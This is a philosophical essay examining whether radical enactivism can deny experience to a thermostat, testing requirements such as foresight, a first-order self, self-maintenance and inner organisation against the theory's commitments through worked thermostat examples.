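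He could fairly object that the hesitating thermostat is only a toy version of his theory. Its four options are fixed, whereas the concepts in his theory belong to networks that change as a creature learns. His notion of entropy also depends on how possible states are spread over many levels of processing. But he doesn't specify how many levels a system needs, and he acknowledges that he hasn't solved the hard problem. He thinks he has replaced it with the better question of why the dissipation of information in perception should give rise to experience.

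Schetselaar draws on evidence from people who wear prisms that distort their view. After they actively engage with their surroundings, things look normal to them again. Sensorimotor theorists usually take this as support for their theory. Schetselaar objects that the prisms are still there, so the dependencies between movement and visual input remain different from what they were. The real positions of objects, and so the outgoing signals needed to reach them, have stayed the same. He also cites an experiment in which people watched a rapid stream of items containing two targets. When the second target came soon after the first, people could still report it fairly well but rated it as hard to see. He suggests that information in a form ready for action may be less conscious. But the participants were conscious throughout, as in the experiments with the faulty mouse, so these findings don't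 show that holding back an action could give experience to a system that had none.

### A thermostat that compares futures

A creature that holds back can use the time to predict where each option would lead. Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, treats this kind of prediction as the mark of consciousness. He starts by claiming that anything that lasts must keep returning to a limited range of states. For example, a drop of oil in water keeps a measurable size, while a drop of ink disperses. He defines a state's surprise as −ln p, where p is the probability of finding the system in that state. No feeling of surprise is involved. A system that lasts therefore tends to avoid surprising states. The free energy principle describes any such system as drawing inferences, and Friston applies this description to viruses and even to natural selection. He doubts that either is conscious, so he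 needs a further condition.

Friston adds the condition of temporal depth. A virus responds to present conditions, but a vegan, in his example, can simulate several futures that would follow from different actions and choose the least surprising one. Since consequences come after actions, this requires a model that extends into the future. He says such a model also covers the past, because the present has to fall somewhere within it. A conscious creature selects among its own possible futures, whereas evolution selects among many organisms. He proposes that consciousness is "nothing more than inference about *my* future".

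With the model of the room introduced earlier, a thermostat can do something similar. Suppose it is 20 °C inside and 5 °C outside, and the device plans an hour ahead in blocks of 15 minutes. An hour of heating would bring the room to 21.4 °C, and an hour without heating would bring it to 18.6 °C. Heating for only the first half hour would leave it very close to 20 °C. If the device expects temperatures to follow a normal distribution around 20 °C with a standard deviation of half a degree, 21.4 °C and 18.6 °C are each nearly 60 times less probable than 20 °C, and so more surprising by about 4.1 units. The device therefore chooses to heat for half an hour and then stop.

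Friston also expects such a system to act in order to reduce uncertainty. Suppose someone may have opened a window, which would double the rate of heat loss. If the thermostat runs the heater for 15 minutes and the window is shut, the room warms to about 20.4 °C. If the window is open, the heat loss exactly cancels the heating and the room stays at 20 °C. So the thermostat can test whether the window is open by running the heater.

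Engineers already use controllers that plan ahead to heat large buildings, and few people suspect them of having experience. But this device is harder to dismiss as a toy version, because it simulates several futures and selects the least surprising. Friston doesn't specify how far ahead a conscious system must look. He points out that he goes to midnight mass every Christmas, while a virus is unlikely to celebrate its birthday, but a thermostat with a calendar could also follow a yearly schedule.

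A better objection is that a vegan who plans badly may end up cold, hungry or dead, whereas nothing is at stake for the thermostat. But this objection brings back the requirement of self-maintenance and has nothing to do with foresight.

Friston also moves quickly from foresight to experience. He finds it plausible to call these systems conscious because they have "beliefs about what it is like to act". But in his technical vocabulary, a belief is just a probability distribution. The thermostat has such a distribution over the temperatures that would follow from heating, which concerns what would happen, not what heating would be like for the thermostat.

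Friston finds some support in medicine. People with a reduced level of consciousness respond only with reflexes, which deal with the here and now, and researchers who study minimally conscious patients often ask them to imagine an activity such as playing tennis. He suggests that the level of consciousness depends on how far a person's model reaches into the past and future, and that this varies between waking and sleeping. Dreams don't fit this easily, because a dreamer hardly responds to the room and may not be planning anything, but the dream can be vivid. Friston could say that the dreamer's model still reaches far into the past and future, but then responsiveness is a poor guide to how far a model reaches.

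### Telling one's own effects from the world's

To learn from its actions, a system has to distinguish what it has caused from what would have happened anyway. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) argues that experience begins with this distinction. The paper introduces the hard problem with a thermostat, which processes information although there is presumably nothing it is like to be one. It asks why any information processing has a qualitative side.

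Their explanation starts with *valence*, the difference between states that are good and bad for an organism. Natural selection makes some states attractive and others repellent before an organism can pick out any objects. A bacterium is attracted to glucose without distinguishing it as a thing. A multicellular organism has many competing drives, and it can learn what causes good and bad states. It then treats these causes as objects and properties, such as food or the colour red.

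Bennett and colleagues argue mathematically that an organism which learns as well as possible must start from valence and not from a fixed list of objects. Suppose there are N ways of continuing that would keep the organism alive, and some built-in assumption leaves only n of them open. They measure the cost of the assumption as

log₂ N − log₂ n

An assumption that leaves open two of eight ways of staying alive carries a two-bit penalty. Only the distinction between staying alive and dying is safe to build in, because it never rules out a way of staying alive. This result concerns efficient learning within the formal framework, so it doesn't by itself show that valence is felt.

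An organism also has to distinguish causes from signs. Bennett and colleagues imagine Bob, who has seen Alice wear a raincoat only when it rains. If Bob forces her to put one on, her wearing it is no longer evidence of rain. So he must treat a raincoat he made her wear differently from one he merely sees her wearing. An organism that learns to mark its own interventions has what they call a *first-order self*. They equate this with what biologists call reafference. A fly, for example, needs to tell whether it has moved or its surroundings have.

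Our planning thermostat can do this with one subtraction. If it heats the room from 20 °C for 15 minutes, its model predicts a temperature of 35 − 15e^(−0.025), or about 20.4 °C. If the sensor reads 20.9 °C, the thermostat attributes about 0.4 degrees of the rise to its own heating and the remaining 0.5 degrees to an outside source, such as the sun. It can then leave the heater off for longer. O'Regan and Noë's missile separates its own turns from the plane's movements in much the same way.

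The subtraction doesn't seem to give the thermostat experience, and the device clearly falls short of the full proposal. An engineer specified which variable to measure and what the heater does, while an organism has to work these out from valence. Bennett and colleagues also set two preconditions for a first-order self. The organism must be complex enough to register the difference between acting and observing, and its survival must depend on doing so. The thermostat meets the first in a crude way but not the second.

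We can bring the device closer to the proposal. Suppose its battery charges only while the room is between 19 °C and 21 °C, and a flat battery permanently erases everything it has learned. It starts without a model of the room and must learn by trial and error which changes its own switching causes. The engineer breeds these devices as before, copying those that last longest. Such a thermostat has something to lose and a reason to tell its own heating from the sun's. Some people may begin to hesitate to deny that it has experience, but many will still think it is just a thermostat with an unusual power supply.

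Bennett and colleagues could still deny that the thermostat with the special battery is an organism. *From cacophony to hierarchy* lists their theory among those that tie consciousness to a living system's precarious self-maintenance. It contrasts these theories with computational functionalism, whose supporters would reply that metabolism and self-regulation are features of *our* consciousness, not of consciousness as such. If the functionalists are right, the battery is irrelevant, and we still need to know what the original thermostat lacked.

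The argument that a first-order self brings experience with it depends on the meaning of "quality". Bennett and colleagues hold that valence is already qualitative, so everything an organism builds from it has a quality. On their account, the first-order self accompanies everything the organism does, and its quality is what it is like to be that organism. They conclude that a philosophical zombie is impossible, since a human without these qualities would process information less efficiently and so wouldn't be an exact copy. But calling a state "attractive" could mean only that a system tends towards it, as a heated room tends towards 20 °C. In that sense, valence needn't involve feeling, and the gap that Thompson found between sense-making and feeling remains. If "attractive" means that the state feels good, Bennett and colleagues have assumed what they set out to explain.

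Bennett and colleagues are also inconsistent about where experience starts. They write that all living systems experience the world through their bodies, and that there is something it is like to do so. Later, they arrange systems in stages from rocks to humans and deny that there is anything it is like to be a nematode or a jellyfish, which can learn but have no first-order self. On this account, experience begins with a first-order self, in animals such as the housefly. They note that a starving nematode searches more or less at random, while a bee can return to food it found earlier. This may well show that the bee has a better grasp of its own movements. But if all living systems have some experience, a first-order self can't be what separates systems that have experience from those that don't.

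Bennett and colleagues reserve higher orders of self for more complicated social abilities. A raven that pretends to hide food while another raven watches seems to predict how its behaviour looks to the other bird. They call this a second-order self and think that reporting an experience requires one. In humans, a third-order self adds a stable identity over time, which makes commitments and trust possible. Neither is necessary for experience, so a radical enactivist who adopts this proposal needn't deny experience to animals that can't report anything.

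### Three neurons and a liver

Each of these additions to the thermostat requires very little hardware. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) argue in *Consciousness & the Small Network Argument* that this problem is general and shows that current models of consciousness are incomplete. If the main characteristic of consciousness is synchronous firing, then three connected neurons firing in synchrony are conscious. A thermostat is a standard example of a device that links perception to action, and one can describe it as a network of two neurons. A sensory neuron responds to the temperature and connects to an output neuron, which controls the heater. Herzog and colleagues point out that anyone who doesn't want to call such networks conscious has to require further components, which researchers often do only implicitly.

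A theorist can avoid the problem by accepting that small networks are conscious. One who doesn't accept this has to say what the networks lack, which is also difficult. Shevlin (2021), in *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem*, points out that most scientific theories of consciousness are hard to apply to animals and machines, because these are unlikely to share the human architecture exactly. To apply such a theory, one has to decide which parts of the human case are essential.

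SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *The specificity problem* (2022) illustrates this with global workspace theory, which explains consciousness by the sharing of information among many specialised processes. This leaves open how simple the sharing can be, and whether a system must also remember particular events, be aware of itself or make plans. Friston's proposal raises a similar question about foresight. If foresight has to resemble human planning, many animals may not qualify, but if any comparison of possible futures is enough, heating controllers qualify too.

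Shevlin surveys four approaches to this problem, then defends a modified version of a fifth. The fifth approach, by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, makes only light theoretical assumptions. In Shevlin's version, theories and less theoretical research on animals inform and constrain each other. This could help with bees and octopuses, because researchers can check whether abilities that occur together in conscious humans also occur together naturally in these animals. It seems less helpful for thermostats, because an engineer can add whichever ability the researchers look for.

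By contrast, Nicolas Rouleau and Michael Levin's preprint *Brains and Where Else?* argues that many popular theories predict consciousness in fairly simple systems, and that we could even regard the liver as conscious, according to SelfAwarePatterns' *Fundamental and naturalistic panpsychism*. A commenter on the post explains that Rouleau and Levin take about twenty theories, replace words for brains and neurons with more general ones, and see which theories survive. In their conclusion, which the post's author quotes in the comments, they say that minds scale up gradually from single cells, so anyone who thinks consciousness appears suddenly should have to give a principled reason for the break.

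The survey is a good way to find out what a theory's wording allows, but not whether the theory is true. The argument from gradual development is also weaker than it seems, because a process can be gradual without its results being present, even faintly, from the beginning. For example, a fertilised egg has no ability to speak French, though it may gradually develop into an adult who does.

### Scale, combination and degrees

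Engineers can often give a device more of whatever a theory requires without making it a better candidate for experience, so demanding more is a problematic way to exclude small networks. With 15-minute blocks, the planning thermostat has 2⁴, or 16, possible plans for the next hour and 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, for a whole day. Friston notes that some researchers consider such a wealth of possible futures a hallmark of consciousness, but the thermostat gets it just by planning further ahead. If size matters only because it makes some function possible, we still have to answer Chalmers's question of which function that is.

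Bennett and colleagues avoid an arbitrary threshold by requiring only enough complexity to distinguish acting from observing. But a system can make a simple version of that distinction with a single subtraction, so the requirement excludes very little unless it also covers the organism's needs and learning.

One could instead require all the components together. SelfAwarePatterns makes this reply for global workspace theorists. An office computer network shares information widely, but it lacks the body, senses, memory and imagination that surround the workspace in humans. A radical enactivist could similarly require hesitation, foresight, a first-order self and self-maintenance. Our extended thermostat has crude versions of the first three, and its unusual battery gives it something faintly like the fourth. Requiring full versions would exclude the thermostat, but it could easily exclude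 a housefly too, since it is doubtful that a fly compares possible futures. SelfAwarePatterns concedes that the more context one demands, the fewer systems qualify, and that a definition broad enough to include all animals will probably include many other things.

The three theories also can't all be right about what experience does. Schetselaar denies that conscious experience has any effect at the scale of behaviour, but Bennett and colleagues think natural selection produced the qualitative side of information processing because it motivates organisms to act. An engineer can put all the mechanisms into one device, but the theories would still conflict over which part of its activity was experience.

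A third option is to accept that there are degrees of consciousness. SelfAwarePatterns suggests replacing the yes-or-no question with a hierarchy of mere interaction with the environment, automatic behaviour, models of the body and surroundings, causal models, and finally models of these models. Our extended thermostat would rank surprisingly high, because it models what its own heater causes. We can choose the level at which to start using the word "conscious", but this is again a choice about words and doesn't settle whether the thermostat has experience.

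Perhaps nothing settles which inner organisation experience requires. Birch considers *type-B materialism*, the view that experience is a physical property, although we can't work out which one just by analysing our concepts. In fully conscious humans, several candidate properties always occur together. In other animals, some of these properties occur without the others, and Birch argues that it is then indeterminate which of them "phenomenal consciousness" refers to. Foresight and the ability to recognise one's own effects normally occur together in waking people, but an engineer can build either into a thermostat without the other. A radical enactivist who posits that experience is identical to activity faces a similar difficulty, since many kinds of activity also occur together in people.

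If Birch's argument extends to machines, there may be no fact about whether an extended thermostat has experience, because our concept of experience doesn't determine an answer. This is different from saying that the thermostat has a faint experience. The solution would be uncomfortable for anyone who cares about animals, because Birch concludes that, if type-B materialism is correct, the moral status of many non-mammalian animals is also indeterminate.

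## What the requirements cost the theory's radicalness

Radical enactivists face a dilemma. If they say only that experience is responsive activity, they have no reason to deny that a thermostat has experience. If they add a requirement that excludes the thermostat, the requirement, rather than activity, seems to explain experience. A fly and a thermostat are both active in their surroundings, so whatever the requirement mentions, such as the fly's metabolism or the organisation of its brain, has to explain why only the fly has experience.

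Adding a requirement doesn't always make the theory less radical, because some requirements only specify which activities count as experience. A chemist who explains which chemical reactions are burning hasn't found an ingredient of burning in addition to the reaction. Similarly, experience could be activity even if only some activities are experiences. But other requirements bring in something outside the activity. A woman becomes a widow because her spouse dies, not because of anything she is doing. A radical enactivist who explained experience this way would no longer be explaining it by activity.

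Radical enactivists themselves set a high standard for justifying such requirements. In *Extensive enactivism*, Hutto and colleagues criticise internalists such as Robert Rupert, who believe that cognition happens entirely inside the head. Rupert proposes that a state is cognitive if it belongs to an integrated set of mechanisms that together produce cognitive phenomena. Hutto and colleagues reply that even if we could identify the most integrated mechanisms precisely, we would need a theory of cognition to justify calling only those mechanisms cognitive, rather than just stipulating it. The same objection applies to a radical enactivist who says, without explaining why, that only living things have experience.

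Hutto and colleagues concede that without content there is "no obvious alternative way" to establish scientifically what counts as cognitive. They make this point against internalists, who need to distinguish cognition from its surroundings, and the point is about cognition rather than experience. But radical enactivists can't use content to pick out basic experience either, so they have the same difficulty.

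### Four requirements and three commitments

The table shows how each requirement affects the three radical commitments. "Kept" means a radical enactivist who adopts the requirement can hold the commitment unchanged, "weakened" means they can hold only a qualified version, and "lost" means they have to give it up.

| Requirement | No content in basic minds | Experience is activity, not an inner product | No extra ingredient |
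|---|---|---|---|
| A wide range of abilities | Kept for flexible responses, doubtful for planning, and lost if basic minds must be able to report what they perceive. | Weakened. Abilities show in activity, but a paralysed person has many that they can't exercise. | Kept. A range of responses is a pattern in the interaction itself. |
| A history of selection or learning | Kept. Past success can give a response a function without making it correct or incorrect about anything. | Lost. Two systems could be doing exactly the same thing and differ in experience. | Lost. The past is a further fact, over and above what the system is doing. |
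| A living, self-maintaining body | Kept. A cell can rebuild itself without representing anything. | Weakened. Self-maintenance is an activity, but much of it is chemistry inside the body. | Weakened. Metabolism is an ordinary natural process, but it is an addition to sensing and acting. |
| A particular inner organisation | Kept for simple mechanisms, doubtful for comparing possible futures. | Weakened if the inner processes are part of a wider activity, lost if they are enough by themselves. | Weakened. Interaction explains experience only with the help of a certain architecture. |

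Activities take time, so a creature's recent past can plausibly be part of what it is doing. If a conversation lasts an hour, what someone said ten minutes ago is part of it. A radical enactivist might object to the verdicts on history on this basis, but the deaths of slow flies a million years ago aren't part of what a fly is doing when it dodges a hand. Hutto and Myin say that a creature's history *shapes* its present tendencies, which is true, but a creature without that history could have the same tendencies.

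Enactivists who think life is enough for experience could also argue that requiring life adds no extra ingredient. According to *An enactive account of placebo effects*, most enactivists think that a bacterium's dealings with its surroundings already support a simple kind of awareness. Radical enactivists can't make this argument if they believe, as Hutto and Myin do, that an organism can respond to what matters to it without feeling anything. They need something more than life to separate the creatures that feel from those that don't.

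### Does prediction need content?

The most direct challenge to the denial of content is in Lloyd's commentary *Not-Quite-So Radical Enactivism*. Lloyd argues that distinguishing our conscious interactions from the rest seems to require "representational guidance". This could mean that *researchers* need representations, such as people's reports, to find out which activities are conscious. A radical enactivist can accept that, because the theory allows language to have content, and using reports to identify conscious activities doesn't imply that the activities themselves involve representations. It could also mean that the creature itself needs representations to single out its conscious activities, in which case basic minds would have content.

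Only the claim about the creature threatens the theory, and our unawareness of many of our interactions doesn't establish that claim. Conscious and unconscious interactions must differ somehow, but not necessarily in representation. The challenge for a radical enactivist is to say what the difference is.

Downey (2017), in *Radical Sensorimotor Enactivism & Predictive Processing*, turns to attention. Sensorimotor theorists already hold that perception is conscious only when the perceiver attends, but Downey objects that they either leave attention unexplained or explain it by representation. He starts from the philosopher Christopher Mole's theory that attention is a manner of doing something, not a process. We explain a process such as combustion by describing what happens to the fuel. But haste is a manner, and no single process occurs both when people publish a newspaper hastily and when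 they walk to the station hastily. According to Mole, someone does a task attentively if they know how to do it, are applying that knowledge, and are using their cognitive resources in unison to perform it.

Treating attention as a manner of acting suits radical enactivism well, since it makes attention a feature of the activity rather than a separate product of the brain. But Mole's theory relies on content, because he counts a process as cognitive only if it works on representations whose content helps determine what the agent is thinking or perceiving. Downey wants to keep the theory without the representations. Following Ryle, he understands knowing how to do something as being disposed to behave in certain ways, and he describes the brain as a causal link between sensory input and movement.

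The thermostat shows why removing the representations is risky. It is disposed to switch on the heater when the room gets cold, it regularly does so, and its few parts work together on this single task. If attention requires nothing else, the thermostat is fully attentive. Mole can answer that the thermostat has no cognitive resources, because it has no representations with content for an agent. Downey needs to define "cognitive" another way or explain why only an organism can attend. We may well be able to describe attention without mentioning content, but it is then harder to exclude the thermostat.

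Downey also argues that predictive processing can explain the brain's part in perception without representation. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input at many levels, each predicting the activity of the level below. Lower levels pass up only the signals that higher levels did not predict, and the brain uses these errors to improve its predictions. Downey thinks that his form of enactivism, combined with a non-representational version of this theory, explains conscious perception better than predictive processing does alone.

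Gärtner and Clowes (2017), in *Enactivism, Radical Enactivism and Predictive Processing*, are sceptical about removing representations from predictive processing. They call the theory, as its supporters usually present it, "ultra-representational". On this account, the brain models the causes of its input on many scales of space and time, and uses the same models for imagining and dreaming. They examine Hutto's proposal to describe all this without content. They find his version more economical, but doubt that it explains anything better than the alternatives.

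They doubt that removing content has a benefit, but Hutto could still be right that the theory doesn't need content. Suppose the room turns out warmer than the planning thermostat predicted. An engineer would say that the prediction was wrong. But inside the device, a circuit and the sensor each produce a voltage, and another circuit responds to the difference. A radical enactivist can say that "wrong" is part of the engineer's description and that the voltages, like tree rings, aren't about anything.

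Matthen would probably disagree, since the planning thermostat seems to pass his test of treating information according to its logic. It correctly combines the present temperature with the rates of heating and heat loss to work out the later temperature. Hutto and Myin can reply that an engineer arranged the circuits to follow this logic, so the device's states needn't have any content of their own. That reply is less convincing for an animal that learns to make such predictions by itself, because its predictions guide what it does without anyone interpreting them.

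Comparing possible futures is harder to describe without content than correcting a prediction. Suppose the thermostat compares heating for a full hour with other options and never selects it. The room then never gets as warm as an hour's heating would make it, so no state of the device can covary with the room being that warm. But the device can't compare its options unless one of its states relates specifically to that outcome. Covariance with actual temperatures doesn't explain this relation. A radical enactivist could explain it by the fact that the state would start an hour's heating if the device selected that option. This avoids content, but only by identifying the state by its causal role, which is how functionalists identify mental states.

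Radical enactivists could concede that planning needs representations and limit their theory to simpler minds. *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition* calls a similar division a "quick and dirty" solution, because it needs a sharp line between higher and lower cognition. It proposes instead that higher cognition develops gradually out of lower cognition, without our ancestors ever needing inner representations.

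The dispute matters less for basic experience than for cognition in general. If flies don't plan, a radical enactivist who believes flies have experience can't make planning a requirement for experience, whether or not planning involves content. They could instead require a simpler kind of prediction, in which a system registers the difference between expected and actual input. They also have a better case that this kind doesn't involve content, but engineers can easily build it into a thermostat.

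### Is experience still activity if it depends on the brain?

Inner mechanisms don't have to involve content. Wheeler (2015), in *The Revolution will not be Optimised*, illustrates this with the female cricket that finds a mate by following his song, an example Hutto and Myin also use. According to Barbara Webb, who studied this behaviour with robots, the cricket has a specialised neuron connected to each ear. The activity of these neurons dies away at a rate that fits the rhythm of the male's song, so a song with the wrong rhythm doesn't produce the right movements. The cricket can therefore pick out the right song without representing it.

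Wheeler uses the example against Hutto and colleagues, who claim that once we give up content, we have no clear reason to deny that cognition is an activity that includes the world. He points out that an internalist can also accept the explanation of the cricket. The internalist holds that all the cricket's cognition happens inside the cricket and depends on the song as an outside cause. Giving up content therefore doesn't show that cognition, or experience, extends beyond the head.

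Hutto and colleagues compare perceiving with driving. A car's engine is inside the car, but driving doesn't happen inside the car, and it depends on the road as well as the engine. Wheeler could answer with his distinction between what an activity is for a person and the machinery that makes it possible. Even if perceiving is a relation between a person and the world, it doesn't follow that the machinery of perception extends into the world. The comparison also leaves open whether experience is more like the driving or the engine. An engine can run while the car is parked, and if a dream is similar, a sleeper's brain could produce an experience without any of the activity that usually goes with it.

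Hutto and Myin say in *Radicalizing Enactivism* that we can't fully understand experience without considering interactions with the world, but that experience itself might still depend on the brain alone. Michael Roberts argues that this is inconsistent with their other claims. He distinguishes explaining how something came about from explaining what it consists in. A meteorologist can explain how a tornado came about by describing the weather fronts that met beforehand, or what it consists in by describing how the air inside it rotates. If experience depends on the brain alone, then interactions with the world, like the weather fronts, help explain how experiences came about but not what they consist in.

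This is a problem for Hutto and Myin because of how they defend the identity of experience and activity. They say that we can't describe what an experience is like without mentioning our interactions with things, and their scientific account of perception also describes interactions. Roberts thinks this similarity in structure makes the identity plausible, though Hutto and Myin don't put it that way. But if experience consists only of brain processes, the similarity disappears. Someone's experience of a tomato involves moving around it and seeing more of it, and neither the tomato nor the movement is in the brain. So Hutto and Myin have to give up either their concession about the brain or their main reason for believing the identity.

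Roberts seems right about perception, but he limits his argument to it and says enactivists needn't treat pain or emotion as interaction. A radical enactivist could therefore hold that seeing a tomato is an interaction with it and that dreaming of one is a process in the brain. This would explain why a sleeper can have experience at one moment and not at another. But the claim that experience is activity in one's surroundings would no longer cover every experience. If it also didn't cover pain, the theory would leave out what may be one of the most basic kinds of experience.

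The similarity Roberts describes is also little help with the thermostat. A thermostat's heating cycle is an interaction too, but we can't compare it with a description of what it is like to be a thermostat, because we have none. The similarity may support identifying an experience with what someone is doing when we already know they are having one, but we can't use it to find out whether there is an experience.

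Noë objects to Hutto and Myin for a different reason. He thinks experience without content is only sensation, and compares their view with one he finds in Descartes. On that view, physical stimulation causes qualities in the mind, such as a patch of red, and we habitually infer from these what is in front of us. Hutto and Myin say that perceptual experiences can prompt beliefs about the world but aren't themselves true or false. Noë takes this to mean that the experiences don't refer to the world. If he is right, removing content turns experience into something much like the inner product that radical enactivists reject.

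His interpretation is uncharitable. Hutto and Myin also say that there is a way the world is experienced in perception, and that even basic minds can be directed at things. But he is harder to answer if experience might depend on the brain alone. Something that happens only in the head, has no content and feels a certain way is very close to what philosophers traditionally called a sensation. A radical enactivist has a better answer if they treat the brain's organisation as necessary but not sufficient for experience, as a working engine is for driving. They then have to identify some wider activity that the dreamer is engaged in.

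### Does a requirement turn the theory into functionalism?

Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what brings it about, how it affects behaviour and how it interacts with other mental states. They usually add that different materials could play the same role, so a creature made of silicon could have a mind like ours. A radical enactivist who specifies how a system must be organised to have experience seems to be doing something similar.

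Gonçalves (2025), in *Enactivism and the cognitivist triad*, argues that autopoietic enactivism is a form of functionalism in which the functional role belongs to the whole organisation of a living thing rather than to individual states such as beliefs. On this view, anything that produced itself, adapted and remained autonomous would count as both alive and cognitive, whatever it was made of.

Gonçalves finds support in how the theory developed. A cell makes its own membrane, but a large animal has no obvious equivalent. Its skin marks where it ends, but the animal takes in food and oxygen through organs deep inside it. Gonçalves thinks enactivists solved this problem by moving from autopoiesis to the broader notion of autonomy, which doesn't require a physical boundary. This gave organisation priority over material, which is a typically functionalist step. He thinks even a person and their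 notebook can form an autonomous system.

Gonçalves adds that larger autonomous systems always rest on living cells, or on something else that works like a cell. This condition admits a person with a notebook but excludes a thermostat's heating cycle, which might otherwise meet the broad definition because it also keeps itself going. So the thermostat is still excluded because it doesn't produce itself, and calling the theory functionalist doesn't explain why self-production would matter for experience. Gonçalves's argument is about cognition and would need a further step to apply to experience.

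His claim and the claim in *Multiscale integration* that autopoietic enactivists reject the usual starting point of functionalist arguments can both be true, though they seem to conflict. That starting point belongs to the debate about whether minds extend beyond the head, in which functionalists begin with an individual thinker and ask whether something outside, such as a notebook, could play the same role as a memory inside. Autopoietic enactivists can refuse to begin there and still define living and thinking by how a system is organised.

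Radical enactivists could become functionalists without accepting content, since functionalism doesn't imply representation, as Hutto and colleagues themselves point out. They object that functionalism without representation is nearly empty, because it gives us no principled way to decide what a system's inputs and outputs are. A thermostat's input could be the room's temperature or the bending of a metal strip, and its output could be the closing of a switch or the warming of the room. Each choice gives the device a different role. The objection is reasonable, but it applies to activity too, because whether the thermostat is flipping a switch or regulating the room's temperature also depends on where we take its activity to begin and end.

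Hutto and colleagues try to answer such questions by examining how people ordinarily talk about minds. Like Degenaar and O'Regan, they appeal to Wittgenstein's outer criteria, but they add that the behaviour is already expressive and mindful, not "mechanical or thoughtless". They consider this view truer to common sense than functionalism, which they say adds a theory of inner causes that ordinary people don't hold.

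Requiring behaviour to be mindful rather than mechanical would exclude the thermostat, whose behaviour is clearly mechanical. But "mindful" already implies having a mind, so the requirement doesn't help when we aren't sure whether a fly experiences anything as it dodges a hand. A functionalist who specifies a role at least tells us what to look for in the fly, even if we doubt that the role is enough for experience.

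Functionalism most threatens the radical enactivist claim that experience is activity. Radical enactivists identify experience with concrete activity, but a functionalist may identify it with a role that very different activities could play. A radical enactivist can combine these views by saying that experience is whatever activity plays the right role. The role then specifies which activities are experiences, much as a chemical definition specifies which reactions are burning. This seems the best option for a radical enactivist who wants a requirement about organisation, though it makes their theory less distinctive. It also revives Block's objection that a machine could play the same role without experiencing anything.

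### Less radical is not less true

A theory can become less radical and more accurate at the same time, because its radicalness depends on how much of the orthodox view it rejects, and some of that view may be right. If dreaming depends mainly on what happens in the brain, radical enactivists should say so, even if this weakens their claim that experience is activity in one's surroundings. Accepting that thermostats have experience would preserve all three commitments, but that isn't evidence that thermostats have it.

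Gärtner and Clowes question how much radicalness the theory has to lose. They say an approach can transform a science's concepts by revealing new mechanisms or by changing how scientists work. They think predictive processing may reveal new mechanisms, because it offers a new account of how the brain works. Radical enactivism, in their view, does neither, because it isn't concerned with mechanisms and is only one of several ways to develop enactivism. Wheeler adds that even if nobody has yet explained content in natural terms, this may just be an unsolved research problem. He thinks scientists should replace a well-established framework only when a rival explains and predicts more.

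Noë has a different idea of what being radical requires. He thinks Hutto and Myin react against the usual notions of content and representation when they should rethink them. He still bases experience on practical knowledge of sensorimotor dependencies, because he doesn't want to reduce mind to something that isn't mind. He argues that if we begin with only the interactions among a brain, a body and their surroundings, we will never get back to the person or animal that has the experience.

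Requiring knowledge lets Noë easily exclude the thermostat, since its actions affect its sensor but it doesn't know that they do. In exchange, he openly gives up the commitment to explaining experience without an extra ingredient. To decide which simple creatures have experience, we then need to know which of them have the right kind of knowledge. If we can't tell without already knowing which of them have minds, the theory gives us no independent way to decide.

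Radical enactivists who adopt a requirement should therefore expect it to explain something that interaction alone doesn't. Hutto and colleagues give a good example of such a gain in research on behaviour. Chemero surveyed 116 papers on how animals explore objects and found that most didn't describe the objects well enough for other researchers to repeat the experiments. It matters, for instance, whether an animal can climb on an object. Experimenters who pay attention to what objects allow animals to do will get better results whether or not the animals feel anything, so this success is no evidence for a theory of experience.

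A requirement about inner organisation could offer a comparable gain for experience. It might explain why a sleeper starts to dream at four in the morning, and researchers could test this by waking people and asking whether they were dreaming. Requiring life helps to determine which system is the candidate for having an experience, and it explains how things can go well or badly for that system by its own standard. Both requirements still weaken the theory's radical commitments.

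The other two requirements are worse tradeoffs. Radical enactivists who require a history of selection have to give up two commitments. That history explains what a response is for, but it doesn't explain any difference in experience that we have independent reason to believe in. Those who require a wide range of responses give up very little if the responses don't include planning or report, but the requirement also explains very little, since nobody has said why a wider range would bring experience.

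Even the tests on sleepers would not settle whether a thermostat has experience. They could show what distinguishes dreaming from dreamless sleep in people, who already have living bodies and human brains. A radical enactivist would also need to know whether the same organisation would bring experience to a system without a living body or a human brain.
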